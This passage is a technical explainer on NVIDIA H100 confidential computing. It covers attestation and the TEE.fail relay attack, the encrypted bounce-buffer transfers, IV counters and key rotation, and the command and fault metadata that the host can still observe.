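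The local verifier still needs a network connection. Without one, its revocation request times out and attestation fails. For sites with no connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a system on the customer's premises that stores copies of the manifests and revocation data. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. The stored data can also become outdated, as Nertney warned in 2023 about offline verification in general. If NVIDIA revokes a GPU, an isolated site will continue to accept it until someone updates the copy.

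An NVIDIA outage can also stop customers who use another company's attestation service. Intel Trust Authority, Intel's attestation service, sends GPU evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) and issues no token if NRAS is unavailable (Intel, 2026). Intel now offers an optional local GPU verifier, but it still depends on NVIDIA for manifests and revocation status.

### The ready switch

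In CC-on mode, the driver accepts no work until a bit that NVIDIA calls GPU-Ready is set. NVIDIA's attestation software can set this bit after a successful check. By default, the local verifier lets applications use the GPU only if the check succeeds.

The switch does not require proof of attestation. NVIDIA notes that users can also set it by hand, so an administrator inside the CVM could do so without checking anything. The switch therefore protects against forgetting to attest, but not against deliberately skipping it.

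The bit that admits workloads is already set in devtools mode, so a startup script that only tests whether a small CUDA program runs would accept a devtools GPU. The script needs to check the attestation result instead, because attestation fails in that mode.

Customers outside the CVM also cannot rely on the switch, because they cannot see who set it or why. They can instead encrypt the model or data beforehand and release the decryption key only after checking the attestation evidence. They then control admission regardless of how the switch is set.

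NVIDIA recommends attesting regularly as well as at startup. The firmware cannot change without a reset, and a reset destroys the session keys, so later checks are most likely to reveal a new revocation or a security event that the GPU has recorded in its measurements.

### Which CVM holds the GPU

According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a design that combines CPU and GPU protections, the GPU's attestation evidence lets a customer verify that a Hopper GPU is genuine and in confidential mode. The evidence does not identify the machine the GPU is in or who holds its session keys.

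The CVM can link the report to the GPU that will receive its data because its driver requests the report through the session it shares with that GPU, provided that the verifier also checks the certificates from the handshake. A remote customer has only one report from a CPU and another from a GPU. A dishonest operator could present a CPU report from one server, forward the nonce to an H100 in another and return that GPU's genuine report.

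The CPU's attestation normally prevents this. If it shows that the CVM started with unmodified software, the customer can trust that the software requested evidence from the GPU that is actually attached. *C8s* (2026), a design for running containers in CVMs, therefore treats the CPU as the trust anchor and checks the GPU's evidence alongside the CPU's.

The GPU cannot compensate for a weak CPU report, because the SPDM handshake authenticates only the GPU. The driver presents no certificate, so the GPU cannot verify that the driver is running in a CVM. A genuine H100 in CC-on mode might therefore produce valid evidence while serving an ordinary VM, whose memory the host can read.

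Intel therefore calls GPU-only attestation incomplete and recommends a composite version. Its software collects separate evidence from the CVM and the GPU, and the final token contains both results. The single token is convenient for the customer, but it does not prove that the CVM and the GPU are connected. The customer still has to trust the CVM's software for that.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published an attack that undermined this reliance on the CPU. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that they probed a server's main-memory bus with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They recovered a key used in Intel's attestation from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With that key, they could sign false TDX reports for software that had no hardware protection.

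They then presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. In two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running containers under TDX, they passed NVIDIA's attestation while the programs ran outside any TEE. They did not need to break the H100 or forge its signature, because the attestation came from a real GPU. Only the CPU report could have assured the customer that the GPU was theirs, and that report was false.

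The team also attacked AMD's SEV-SNP and extracted signing keys from a program inside a CVM on a Zen 5 processor. But they do not report forging AMD's attestation, so they demonstrated the borrowed GPU report only on Intel systems.

Neither CPU maker plans to fix the problem. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published on October 28, Intel says the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, AMD gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel considers it impossible to fix the memory encryption of current CPUs through a microcode update.

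These replies are hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's stated goal of stopping leaks through interposers on the main-memory bus. NVIDIA cannot meet that goal alone, because the driver's keys and the customer's plaintext are in the CVM's memory.

The attack requires physical access to the server, so it matters less to a customer who trusts a large cloud provider to secure its data centers than to one who rents from an unknown operator. Chuang and colleagues were especially concerned about blockchain networks that accept any computer with a valid attestation, wherever it is.

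### Binding the evidence together

One response is to put the GPU's report inside the CPU's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that combines NVIDIA's attestation report with information about the server and embeds the result in the TDX report's user-data field. That field holds only 64 bytes, so the CVM presumably stores a hash. Intel's signature then covers both pieces of evidence, and nobody can substitute another GPU report afterward.

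This prevents tampering by anyone who cannot sign a TDX report. It does not by itself stop the attack Chuang and colleagues demonstrated, because someone with a stolen Intel key could sign a false report covering any GPU evidence. Placing information about the CVM in the GPU's nonce would be similarly weak, since a remote H100 will sign whatever nonce it receives.

Another approach proves where the CVM is running. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links the CVM's attestation to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records how a machine started. The two kinds of evidence have separate roots of trust, the CPU maker and the cloud provider, and the method checks that both come from the same physical machine. The paper formally proves that the method resists relayed evidence even when the host's software is malicious.

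A stolen Intel key would no longer be enough, since the attacker would also need matching evidence from an approved data center. But the customer has to trust the provider to control physical access to its machines, which confidential computing was partly meant to make unnecessary. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, in which customers accept only specific CPUs known to be in secure locations. Both methods establish where the CPU is, but the customer still depends on the CVM's software to confirm that the GPU is attached to it.

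## How data crosses the encrypted bounce buffer

After the customer accepts the GPU's attestation, CUDA programs in the CVM can copy data to the H100 with the same calls they use on an ordinary machine. Each copy passes through the encrypted bounce buffer, and both ends count the messages to stop the host from replaying old ones. But the count can run out, and the first general release of the software could not change the key when that happened.

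### Copying data to the GPU

Suppose a program needs to send the GPU a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, each two bytes long. The matrix takes up 32 mebibytes (MiB) and starts out as plaintext in the CVM's private memory. The program calls `cudaMemcpyAsync`, CUDA's function for copying data in the background. The transfer then takes four steps:

1. CUDA's library detects that the GPU is in confidential mode. It selects the key for traffic to the copy engine it will use, and the next IV in its count.
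2. The CPU reads the plaintext from private memory, encrypts it with AES-GCM, and writes the ciphertext and its authentication tag to shared memory.
3. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext and the tag across PCIe by DMA.
4. The copy engine decrypts the data with its own copy of the key and its own IV, writes the plaintext to the CPR and checks the tag.

CUDA's library is closed source, so outsiders have had to work out the CPU's part by intercepting the library's calls. The most detailed account is in *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that speeds up language models on confidential GPUs by encrypting data before the GPU requests it. They found that CUDA encrypts through the OpenSSL function `EVP_EncryptUpdate`, and they replaced that function with their own code on an H100. The modified system ran language models successfully, which is good evidence that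 they had understood the process.

They also found that CUDA's encryption function writes its output directly into shared memory, which avoids building the ciphertext in private memory and then copying it across. This doesn't expose the data, because the host sees only ciphertext even if it reads the memory while the CPU is still writing.

With confidential computing on, the CPU encrypts data inside the `cudaMemcpyAsync` call, so a function meant to return immediately blocks the program until encryption finishes. The call took 163 microseconds for a 1-megabyte copy and about 5.3 milliseconds for 32 megabytes. With confidential computing off, it returned in under 2 microseconds regardless of the copy's size.

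The host's access to the data changes along the route:

| Location | Form of the data | Who can read the contents | Result if the host tampers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVM's private memory | Plaintext | The CVM | The CPU blocks the change or reports an error |
| Bounce buffer | Ciphertext and tag | Only the CVM and the GPU, though anyone can copy the ciphertext | The tag does not match |
| PCIe bus | Ciphertext and tag | Only the CVM and the GPU, though an interposer can record the ciphertext | The tag does not match |
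| CPR | Plaintext | The GPU's own engines | The PCIe firewall blocks the access |

If a tag does not match, decryption fails and the software raises an error, according to Nertney. The host can therefore make a copy fail by corrupting or withholding the ciphertext, but it cannot substitute other data of its choice.

### Copying results back

To copy data back to the CVM, the copy engine reads plaintext from the CPR, encrypts it with the key for outgoing traffic and writes the ciphertext and tag across PCIe to a bounce buffer. The GPU then signals the CVM that the data is ready. Software in the CVM decrypts the ciphertext into private memory and checks the tag. As before, the host can copy or corrupt the ciphertext in shared memory and on the bus.

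On this route, the integrity check runs in software. OpenSSL returns decrypted bytes before it has verified the tag, so CUDA has to keep the program from using them until verification finishes. The copy engine has the same problem with data that arrives in the CPR.

The host can also change a shared page while the CVM is reading it. The receiver can guard against this by copying the ciphertext into private memory before checking it, so that it decrypts the same bytes it checked. Gu and colleagues saw NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver do this with messages from the GSP. It is unclear whether CUDA does the same with bulk data.

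### How large the pieces are

A bounce buffer has a limited size, so CUDA moves a large array in pieces. Asad and Grunseid measured these pieces in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), using a B200, which has the same kind of bounce buffer as the H100. They attached a probe to OpenSSL's decryption path and copied 8.25 gibibytes (GiB) from the GPU to the CVM. The probe recorded 17,505 calls that processed 8.44 GiB, an average of about 517 kilobytes per call. They report that this average matches the size of the bounce buffer.

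The exact size is probably 512 kibibytes (KiB), or 524,288 bytes. The average would then be slightly below the maximum, as expected if most calls emptied a full buffer and a few handled less data.

At 512 KiB per chunk, the 32-MiB matrix needs 64 chunks. AES operates on 16-byte blocks, so each chunk contains 32,768 of them. If each chunk also has the usual 16-byte tag, the tags add only 1 KiB to the transfer. If CUDA's count is 1,000 when the copy begins, the chunks use IVs 1,000 to 1,063, and the next message on that channel uses 1,064.

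This example assumes that each chunk is a separate message. The probe could not prove this, because OpenSSL also lets a program process one long message over several calls. Separate messages are more likely because they let the copy engine check each buffer on its own and let CUDA reuse that buffer without waiting for the rest of the matrix.

The example also uses the B200's chunk size, which may differ from the H100's. Tan and colleagues timed copies of 32 bytes, 128 kilobytes, 1 megabyte and 32 megabytes, but the H100's chunk size can't be inferred from their timings. The two largest copies ran at almost the same speed, which would happen with many different chunk sizes. A different chunk size would change the number of messages in the example but not their route.

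### Why these are not Linux's bounce buffers

In a CVM, Linux manages its own pool of bounce buffers with SWIOTLB (software I/O translation lookaside buffer). SWIOTLB predates confidential computing, and Linux originally used it for devices that could access only part of a machine's memory.

SWIOTLB copies data without encrypting it. This is adequate for an encrypted disk, but if a GPU driver passed SWIOTLB a private page of model weights, the kernel would copy the weights into shared memory as plaintext, where the host could read them.

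NVIDIA's driver therefore manages its own buffers. Asad and Grunseid confirmed this on the B200 by watching a tracepoint, a marker in the kernel's code that records each use of SWIOTLB. It fired for virtual disk and network traffic but never for the GPU.

In their 2023 talk, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described how Microsoft's Azure attaches the H100 to an AMD CVM. Azure divides the CVM's addresses at a boundary called vTOM, with private pages below it and shared pages above. Linux's standard DMA functions place their bounce buffers above the boundary automatically. The NVIDIA driver also maps some buffers itself with `vmap()`, a lower-level kernel function, and has to set a flag that marks them as shared. Without the flag, the CVM would treat these buffers as private memory and the GPU could not use them.

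The kernel's SWIOTLB statistics therefore do not measure how much GPU traffic a CVM handles. Enlarging the SWIOTLB pool, a common remedy for slow disks and networks in a CVM, should not speed up GPU copies either.

### Counters and replayed messages

The H100's software takes its IVs from a counter, which cannot repeat a value until it runs out of them. NVIDIA (2024) describes these as "non-repeating, deterministic IVs" in the notes for the first general release. Random IVs could match by chance, so NIST SP 800-38D, the US standard for AES-GCM, allows no more than 2³² messages under one key when they are used.

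Gu and colleagues found that each channel on a copy engine keeps one counter for data going to the GPU and another for data coming back. According to Tan and colleagues, the CVM and the GPU agree on the starting values during initialization and never send the IV with the data.

This last detail is what defeats a replay. Suppose the GPU has accepted messages 41, 42 and 43 on a channel and now expects 44. The host has saved message 41, which is genuine ciphertext with a genuine tag. If the message carried its own IV, the GPU would use 41, find a correct tag and accept the old data again. But the GPU uses the value in its own counter:

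| What the host does | Message that arrives | IV the GPU uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the traffic unchanged | 44 | 44 | Accepted |
| Replays an old message | 41 | 44 | Tag does not match |
| Drops message 44 | 45 | 44 | Tag does not match |
| Swaps messages 44 and 45 | 45 | 44 | Tag does not match |

Without this protection, a host could do damage without decrypting anything. For example, if a company loaded a corrected model, the host could substitute ciphertext saved from the faulty version, and the GPU would run the old weights.

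The changing IV also hides repetition, because the same plaintext encrypts to ciphertexts that look unrelated. If the key and IV both stayed the same, the same plaintext would always give the same ciphertext, and the host could tell when a customer sent the same prompt twice.

PipeLLM, the system from Tan and colleagues, tests these rules in practice. It predicts which data the GPU will need, guesses what the counter will be when the copy takes place, and encrypts the data with that IV in advance. If the counter has already passed the guess, the ciphertext is useless and the CPU has to encrypt the data again. If the counter has not yet reached it, PipeLLM sends one-byte dummy copies until it does. The method works on an H100, so a one-byte copy must advance the counter just as a larger message does. (The actual values follow a cyclic code instead of ordinary counting, but both ends step through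 them in the same order.)

Wrong guesses can also put the encryption at risk. If PipeLLM encrypts one block of data with IV 50 and the program then requests a different block, PipeLLM has to encrypt the second block with IV 50 too, and the host must never have access to both ciphertexts. PipeLLM therefore keeps data it has encrypted on a guess in private memory and moves it to shared memory only after confirming that the guess was right, so it can't write directly to shared memory as CUDA does. Tan and colleagues say only that exposing unused ciphertext is a potential security risk, but the repeated IV is the most likely reason.

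### How a 96-bit IV can run out

Nertney's 2023 white paper gives a limit of 2⁹⁶ − 1 IVs per key. Tan and colleagues measured about 15 microseconds for a 32-byte copy to the H100, and at one copy per 15 microseconds, the IVs would last about 38 quadrillion years. Yet in February 2024, NVIDIA listed IV exhaustion as a known issue that crashed the application and could be remedied only by restarting the CVM.

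This must be because no single counter uses all 96 bits of the IV. Channels that share a key have separate counters, so if two of them started at 1 and the IV contained only the count, their first messages would use the same IV. Part of the IV therefore has to differ between channels.

NIST's standard provides for this with a deterministic construction, in which an IV consists of a fixed field that identifies the encrypting device or context and an invocation field that counts messages. Starting the channels at widely separated points in one large range would have the same effect. In either case, everything that uses the key shares a total of 2⁹⁶ IVs, so each channel gets only some of them.

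NVIDIA's release notes do not give the size of that share, but the warning limits what it could be. The table shows how long counters of different sizes would last on one channel at one copy every 15 microseconds.

| Bits that count messages | Time until the counter runs out |
|---|---|
| 32 | 18 hours |
| 40 | 191 days |
| 48 | 134 years |
| 64 | 8.8 million years |
| 96 | 38 quadrillion years |

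A counter of 48 bits or more would probably not be listed as a known issue. A 32-bit counter fits the warning best, because 32 bits is a standard size in hardware and software and would leave 64 bits to separate the channels. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and a counter a few bits longer would also fit.

A real program would rarely make small copies back to back, so it would take longer to reach the limit. A chatbot server that made 500 copies a second on one channel would use up 32 bits in about 99 days. A program that moved only full 512-KiB chunks would reach the limit after transferring 2.25 petabytes, which would take about four and a half days at the top speed Tan and colleagues measured on the H100. A service could easily run for weeks without a problem and then crash for no apparent reason.

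NVIDIA's release notes refer to a 96-bit IV "for each virtual copy engine", but they don't define that term or mention channels. Gu and colleagues are more specific, and they observed the drivers running. The warning would also make no sense if an engine had one undivided 96-bit counter.

A crash is still the right outcome, because if the counter returned to its starting value, the software would begin to repeat IVs under the same key. A repeated IV exposes how the plaintexts differ and can reveal the secret value used to compute AES-GCM's authentication tags, which would let the host forge messages.

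### How a key wears out

A key can also weaken before any counter runs out, depending on how many 16-byte blocks the software has encrypted under it. In its February 2024 notes, NVIDIA promises confidentiality only up to the limits of the NIST standard and advises customers to study this "cryptographic wear-out" themselves.

AES-GCM makes its stream of pseudorandom bits by encrypting a different input for every block, namely the IV followed by the block's number within the message. AES never maps two different inputs to the same output under one key. The stream therefore never repeats a block, whereas a truly random stream eventually would. Among *n* random blocks there are about *n*²/2 pairs, and the two blocks in a pair match with a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁸. The chance of at least one match is therefore roughly

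*n*²/2 × 1/2¹²⁸ = *n*²/2¹²⁹

An attacker who knows part of the plaintext can recover that part of the stream and look for repeated blocks. Finding none is slight evidence that the stream came from AES. The attacker can also infer that the unknown stream blocks differ from all the known ones, which rules out a few possible plaintexts. This effect improves the attacker's odds over pure guessing, a gain called the advantage, by at most *n*²/2¹²⁹.

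At 10 gigabytes per second, a program encrypts 8.64 × 10¹⁴ bytes in a day, or 5.4 × 10¹³ blocks. Squaring that number and dividing by 2¹²⁹ gives about 2⁻³⁸. Other periods follow in the same way:

| Time under one key at 10 GB/s | Data encrypted | Limit on the attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36 terabytes | 2⁻⁴⁷, or 1 in 130 trillion |
| 1 day | 864 terabytes | 2⁻³⁸, or 1 in 230 billion |
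| 30 days | 26 petabytes | 2⁻²⁸, or 1 in 260 million |
| 1 year | 315 petabytes | 2⁻²¹, or 1 in 1.8 million |

These figures are pessimistic for an H100. Tan and colleagues measured a maximum of 5.83 gigabytes per second for copies to the GPU. The formula squares the amount of data, so the limit at that speed is about a third as high. Few programs copy at full speed all year, and programs that use several copy engines spread the traffic over several keys.

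The practical danger is smaller still. NVIDIA describes a sophisticated attacker who records the ciphertext and tries to break it or the key. To reach the figure for one year, that attacker would have to store 315 petabytes from a single GPU. Even then, the formula gives the chance of noticing a slight departure from randomness, not of reading the customer's data, and noticing it would not help recover the 256-bit key. Wear-out is therefore not a realistic way to steal a model, though a customer might still object to 2⁻²¹ because some security policies demand a much lower figure.

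If the message counter has 32 bits, a single channel would crash before its traffic did much to wear out the key. The channel could send at most 2³² chunks of 2¹⁵ blocks, or 2⁴⁷ blocks, which gives a limit of 2⁻³⁵. The key would wear out further only if several busy channels shared it, so the crash is the more pressing problem for most operators.

### Key rotation

Replacing the key solves both problems, because the counters can start again and the block count returns to zero. It also reduces the total risk, because the risk under each key grows with the square of the data it encrypts. At 10 gigabytes per second, the upper limit on the risk is about 2⁻²¹ for one key used all year. With a new key every day, the 365 daily limits add up to about 2⁻²⁹, or 1 in 640 million.

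In a July 2023 white paper, Nertney wrote that NVIDIA's software rotated keys automatically and let users change the default policy, but cautioned that early releases might not support everything the paper described. When NVIDIA declared confidential computing ready for general use in February 2024, its release notes listed the lack of key rotation as a known issue. Customers had to shut down the CVM and launch it again to get new keys. For a GPU with a large model in memory, this meant resetting the GPU, attesting it again and copying every weight back to it in encrypted form.

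NVIDIA later added key rotation for single Hopper GPUs, though its August 2025 release notes only imply this. The notes list rotation as unavailable in PPCIe and in single-GPU mode on Blackwell, and they advise customers to rotate keys often "in supported modes". The only other mode they cover is single-GPU Hopper.

Customers can choose when key rotation happens by setting how much risk they accept. The function in NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.system_set_conf_compute_key_rotation_threshold_info* takes one setting, the maximum attacker advantage, and NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* lists its minimum and maximum values. The software presumably converts this setting into the amount of data that triggers a rotation.

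If the formula above applies, a limit of *ε* on the advantage allows √(*ε* × 2¹²⁹) blocks per key. A limit of 2⁻⁴⁰ would allow about 400 terabytes, or 11 hours of traffic at 10 gigabytes per second. A limit of 2⁻⁵⁰ would allow 12 terabytes, or 21 minutes of traffic. At 2⁻⁶⁰, the software would have to change the key after 390 gigabytes, every 39 seconds. These limits are illustrations, but they show why NVIDIA might not want customers to choose any value.

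A threshold based on data alone does not prevent IV exhaustion, so the software would also have to track the IV counters. One-byte copies advance the counter but add almost nothing to the number of blocks, so a program that made billions of them could run out of IVs long before it reached the threshold. NVIDIA's August 2025 notes describe IV exhaustion as a crash "in PPCIe mode", which suggests that key rotation on single Hopper GPUs does cover this case.

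The CPU and the copy engine have to change keys at the same point in the traffic. If the CPU encrypted a chunk with the old key after the copy engine had moved to the new one, the tag would not match. The driver probably has to pause each channel, let the pending copies finish, and then install the new key on both sides. Consistent with this, the *CUpti_ActivityConfidentialComputeRotation* record in NVIDIA's profiling interface gives the channel involved and the time of each stage of a key rotation, in nanoseconds. A developer could use these records to check whether a key change had caused an unexplained delay in a program.

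Key rotation must also happen within the existing SPDM session, since a new session would require a reset. The driver and the GPU therefore probably derive the new keys from a secret they already share. If so, rotation limits how much each key is used, but it would not prevent an attacker who had obtained that secret from deriving the new keys too.

PPCIe still lacked rotation in August 2025. Restarting the CVM is a greater burden with PPCIe than on a single GPU because it clears all eight GPUs at once, but the operator can choose when to do it. The notes don't include the counter's size, so the safest course is to schedule restarts based on how many copies the service makes, with a large margin, and to combine small copies into larger ones where possible.

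## How commands and faults cross, and what the host can still see

A copy engine moves data only on a driver's command. These commands cross the same untrusted bus as the data, along with completion signals, error reports and requests to the GPU's firmware. Gu and colleagues traced six kinds of traffic between a CVM and a single H100, using driver versions 550.54.15 and 570.86.15. On the paths they could examine, NVIDIA encrypts almost everything that could contain a secret, but leaves some of the surrounding headers, queue positions and signals in plaintext. The host can therefore learn something about what the GPU is doing, and in a few places it may be able to interfere.

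### How a driver normally submits work

A driver sends a GPU its commands in batches, through a channel. On an ordinary GPU this takes six steps:

1. The driver writes a batch of commands into a block of memory called a pushbuffer.
2. It adds a pointer to the batch to the channel's GPFIFO, a ring of such pointers.
3. It advances GPPUT, a number that marks the newest entry in the ring.
4. It writes the channel's identifier to a register called the doorbell, which prompts the GPU to look at the ring.
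5. The GPU follows the pointer, fetches the commands and runs them.
6. The last command increases the tracking semaphore, a counter in memory that the driver polls to find out which batches have finished.

NVIDIA describes the first four steps in its hardware documentation for Volta, the V100's generation, and recommends semaphores for tracking progress. According to the source code of NVIDIA's UVM driver, the driver reserves a place in the ring before it starts writing a batch, so a finished batch never has to wait for space.

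If these structures stayed in plaintext where the host could reach them, each would expose something different:

| Structure | What the host could learn | What the host could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Pushbuffer | The operations and the memory addresses they use | Make the GPU run other commands |
| Ring and GPPUT | How much work is waiting and where it is | Skip, repeat or redirect batches |
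| Doorbell | Which channel has new work, and when | Wake the GPU for nothing |
| Semaphore | When each batch finishes | Make the driver use results too early or wait forever |

In confidential mode, the host can also access any memory that the driver and the GPU can both use directly. The GPU cannot read the CVM's private pages, and the driver cannot reach the CPR over the bus. NVIDIA therefore had to move each structure into the CPR or protect it with a key while it is in shared memory. The doorbell matters least because it contains no command or address.

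### Calls to the GSP

The kernel-mode driver manages the GPU by sending the GSP remote procedure calls (RPCs), which are requests to perform an operation and report the result. These messages pass through a command queue and a status queue in shared memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver*, which covers an open-source driver for NVIDIA cards, describes the same two queues on ordinary GPUs. NVIDIA seems to have kept its existing design and added encryption.

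To send a command, the driver writes a header with a sequence number and the number of queue slots the message fills. It encrypts the message body in private memory, computes a checksum over the header and the ciphertext, and copies both into the command queue. The GSP verifies the checksum and the authentication tag, decrypts the body and carries out the command. Replies come back through the status queue in the same form. The tag protects against deliberate changes, which the checksum can't do because anyone can recompute it after altering a message.

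Gu and colleagues intercepted all of these calls, matched them against the names of 1,588 command types in NVIDIA's development kit, and then looked at the same memory from the hypervisor. The bodies were encrypted, but the hypervisor could read the headers and a table of 129 addresses that locates both queues and all their slots. The researchers showed that a host administrator can find this table in the CVM's memory and use it to find the message currently in use.

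The header fields in a memory dump from the slides for Gu and colleagues' 2026 conference talk show a queue of 63 slots of 4,096 bytes each, with a write position of 30 and a read position of 35. They also show that one message has the sequence number 2,186 and fills a single slot. The dump does not show the requested operation.

The host can still count and time the calls, and sometimes guess their type. According to Gu and colleagues, it can infer the type of a message that fills more than one slot "with high accuracy", presumably because few commands are that long. CUDA programs involve the kernel-mode driver mainly when they start, create channels, fetch keys and clean up, so the host could probably tell from these calls when a program begins and ends, but they would not show it each kernel the program runs.

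Interference is harder to assess. The host can change the read and write positions, and Gu and colleagues warn that this could make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder calls. They don't report trying it. In the dump, the sequence number also appears in a field that AES-GCM authenticates without encrypting, so the host could not renumber a message without invalidating its tag. If the GSP requires sequence numbers to be in order, a repeated or swapped call would cause an error instead of running twice, limiting the attack to denial of service. The GSP's firmware is closed, so this remains an inference. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue metadata as well as the messages.

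### Small transfers through the GSP

Because the PCIe firewall blocks BAR2 access to the CPR, the driver uses the GSP to copy small structures into or out of the CPR. For a write, the driver encrypts the data, puts it in a bounce buffer and sends an RPC with the size and destination. The GSP then fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into the CPR. For a read, the GSP encrypts the data and the driver decrypts it.

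The size of a transfer is in the encrypted body of the RPC, where the host cannot read it, but the host may be able to infer it from how long the transfer takes. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) of 8 to 4,096 bytes over the life of one CVM. The times formed two groups. From 8 to 256 bytes, size made little difference because the call itself took most of the time. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

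This is a weak signal because it only separates the largest transfers from the rest, about one bit of information per transfer, and reveals nothing directly about their contents. The researchers intercepted the transfers in software they controlled, but a host would have to estimate the transfer times by watching the queues. The researchers did not try to deduce anything about a program from these times.

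Gu and colleagues suggest making every call take the same time or adding random delays. Neither would fully hide a transfer's size. AES-GCM produces ciphertext as long as the plaintext, so a host that compares the bounce buffer before and after a transfer may be able to see how many bytes changed. To hide the size as well, the driver would have to pad small transfers to a standard length.

### Fault reports

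A memory fault occurs when a program or an engine uses an address that the GPU cannot translate or does not allow. The GPU logs each fault in a hardware buffer, which the drivers can read on an ordinary system. In confidential mode, that buffer is in the CPR, so the GSP has to pass the reports to the drivers.

Gu and colleagues wrote a CUDA program that deliberately triggered faults and traced the resulting reports. The UVM driver has two "shadow buffers" in shared memory. One is for replayable faults, which come from the processing cores, and the other for non-replayable faults from other engines, such as the copy engines. The GSP encrypts each report, copies it to the right buffer and notifies the driver through an RPC event. The driver then checks and decrypts the report.

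Each report also has a plaintext field that marks it as valid, probably so that the driver can see whether a report has arrived before trying to decrypt it. The host can read this field, but changing it makes the decryption check fail. According to NVIDIA's driver header file, decrypting a replayable fault depends on the valid bit as well as the ciphertext and the tag. The IV for these reports is a 64-bit counter, which no realistic number of faults would exhaust.

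The only leak Gu and colleagues found here is the position pointer, which the host can read through BAR0. The pointer moves each time the GSP adds a report, so the host can count and time faults. To hold the pointer, NVIDIA reused registers that normally belong to the GPU's access counters, which track how often the GPU accesses regions of memory.

Gu and colleagues rate this risk as low, which is reasonable for a program that copies its data explicitly, where a fault usually means a bug. But UVM handles page faults as part of its normal work, so if a program relies on UVM to move its data, the pointer might show when the program accesses data that is not yet on the GPU. Nobody seems to have measured how much this reveals on an H100.

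### Memory-management commands

The UVM driver must continually send the GPU commands to copy pages and update address translation tables. These commands contain memory addresses, so NVIDIA encrypts them. The copy engines can decrypt a batch of commands like any other data, but only when they receive a command to do so, and that first command would also need protection from the host.

NVIDIA solves this with SEC2, which can check the HMAC signature on a command before running it. SEC2 then sets up other channels inside the CPR, and those channels handle the later traffic.

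The UVM driver uses its one SEC2 channel to set up 16 pairs of channels, enough for the maximum number of batches it can have in progress. Each pair has a work launch channel (WLC), which decrypts and starts batches, and a launch confirmation indicator channel (LCIC), which tracks the WLC's progress and prepares it for the next batch. The two share a logical copy engine, and their rings, GPPUT values and working pushbuffers are in the CPR.

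Signed SEC2 commands also load a fixed routine into each pair. The WLC alternates between a decrypt batch, which never changes, and a run batch, which is different for each job. The LCIC does only one thing, which is to advance the WLC's GPPUT by two entries. To run a job, the driver and the GPU then go through these steps:

1. The driver encrypts the batch it wants to run and puts it in shared memory.
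2. It writes a run batch with the details of this job, encrypts it and puts it in shared memory too.
3. The WLC's decrypt batch, already in the CPR, decrypts the run batch into the CPR.
4. The run batch decrypts the main batch into the CPR, fills in the ring and GPPUT of a channel on another logical copy engine, and starts that channel.
5. The run batch advances the LCIC, which moves the WLC on by two entries, so that its next cycle begins with the decrypt batch again.
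6. The channels update their semaphores, and encrypted copies of these go to shared memory for the driver to read.

An error log in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Use CC in multi-GPU system (with NvSwitch)* supports the first part of this account. The user's driver created the SEC2 channel, then crashed while using it to submit a ring entry for one of the WLCs.

SEC2 would probably be a poor route for all of this traffic. According to comments in NVIDIA's header file, it accepts signed sequences of at most 64 entries, each containing a command's address and value. The UVM driver never needs more than 10 entries, or 80 bytes. A single channel with such short messages is enough to start the other channels, but encrypted batches on the copy engines can be much longer, and 16 can be in progress at once.

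The design relies on the copy engine to stop when a tag is wrong. In a bulk transfer, the driver can keep programs from using bad data that has already reached the CPR. Here the GPU runs each batch right after decrypting it, so the driver cannot intervene. Gu and colleagues say that the WLCs verify the integrity of each batch, but they do not report testing a corrupted one.

#### How the driver learns that a batch has finished

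The GPU keeps the real semaphore in the CPR and gives the driver an encrypted copy. The driver could read the ciphertext while the GPU is still writing it, so NVIDIA's source code for the UVM driver uses a plaintext counter, called the notifier, to detect incomplete updates. The counter is odd during an update and even once the update is complete. The driver reads the notifier, copies the ciphertext and the tag, and reads the notifier again. If both readings are the same even number, it decrypts the value with the IV for that update.

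The driver reports a fatal error if decryption fails or if it runs out of attempts to get a stable copy. According to a comment in the code, every read in NVIDIA's tests succeeded on the first try, and needing ten would count as "active tampering with the data structures". A host could therefore halt the work by corrupting a semaphore, but it could not forge a value that the driver would accept.

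The notifier is unencrypted because the driver has to read it to check whether there is anything to decrypt. It rises by two with every update, so a host watching it could probably count the batches finished on each of these channels. Gu and colleagues do not mention this leak, which is inferred only from how the code reads the counter.

#### The exposed SEC2 queue

The SEC2 channel, which starts the process, is the weakest point on this path. Its ring, GPPUT and tracking semaphore are in shared memory, unencrypted and unsigned. The commands in its pushbuffer are signed but not encrypted, which Gu and colleagues consider acceptable because the commands are predefined and contain no secrets.

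The host can read all of this and could try to point SEC2 at a different batch. The remaining defense is the signature, which should let SEC2 reject any command the driver did not sign. But a valid signature does not by itself show that a command arrived at the right time or in the right place. Gu and colleagues therefore describe the result as a leak of the channel's state and a partial loss of execution integrity, and recommend encrypting these fields as well.

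The exposure probably matters most at startup, when the driver uses this channel to set up the 16 pairs. After that, the important queues are in the CPR.

### Scrubbing freed memory

The firmware wipes the whole GPU at a reset, but memory must also be wiped during a session, when a program frees pages that another may use next. A copy engine does this on an ordinary GPU, but in confidential mode NVIDIA gives the task to SEC2 because it can check signed commands.

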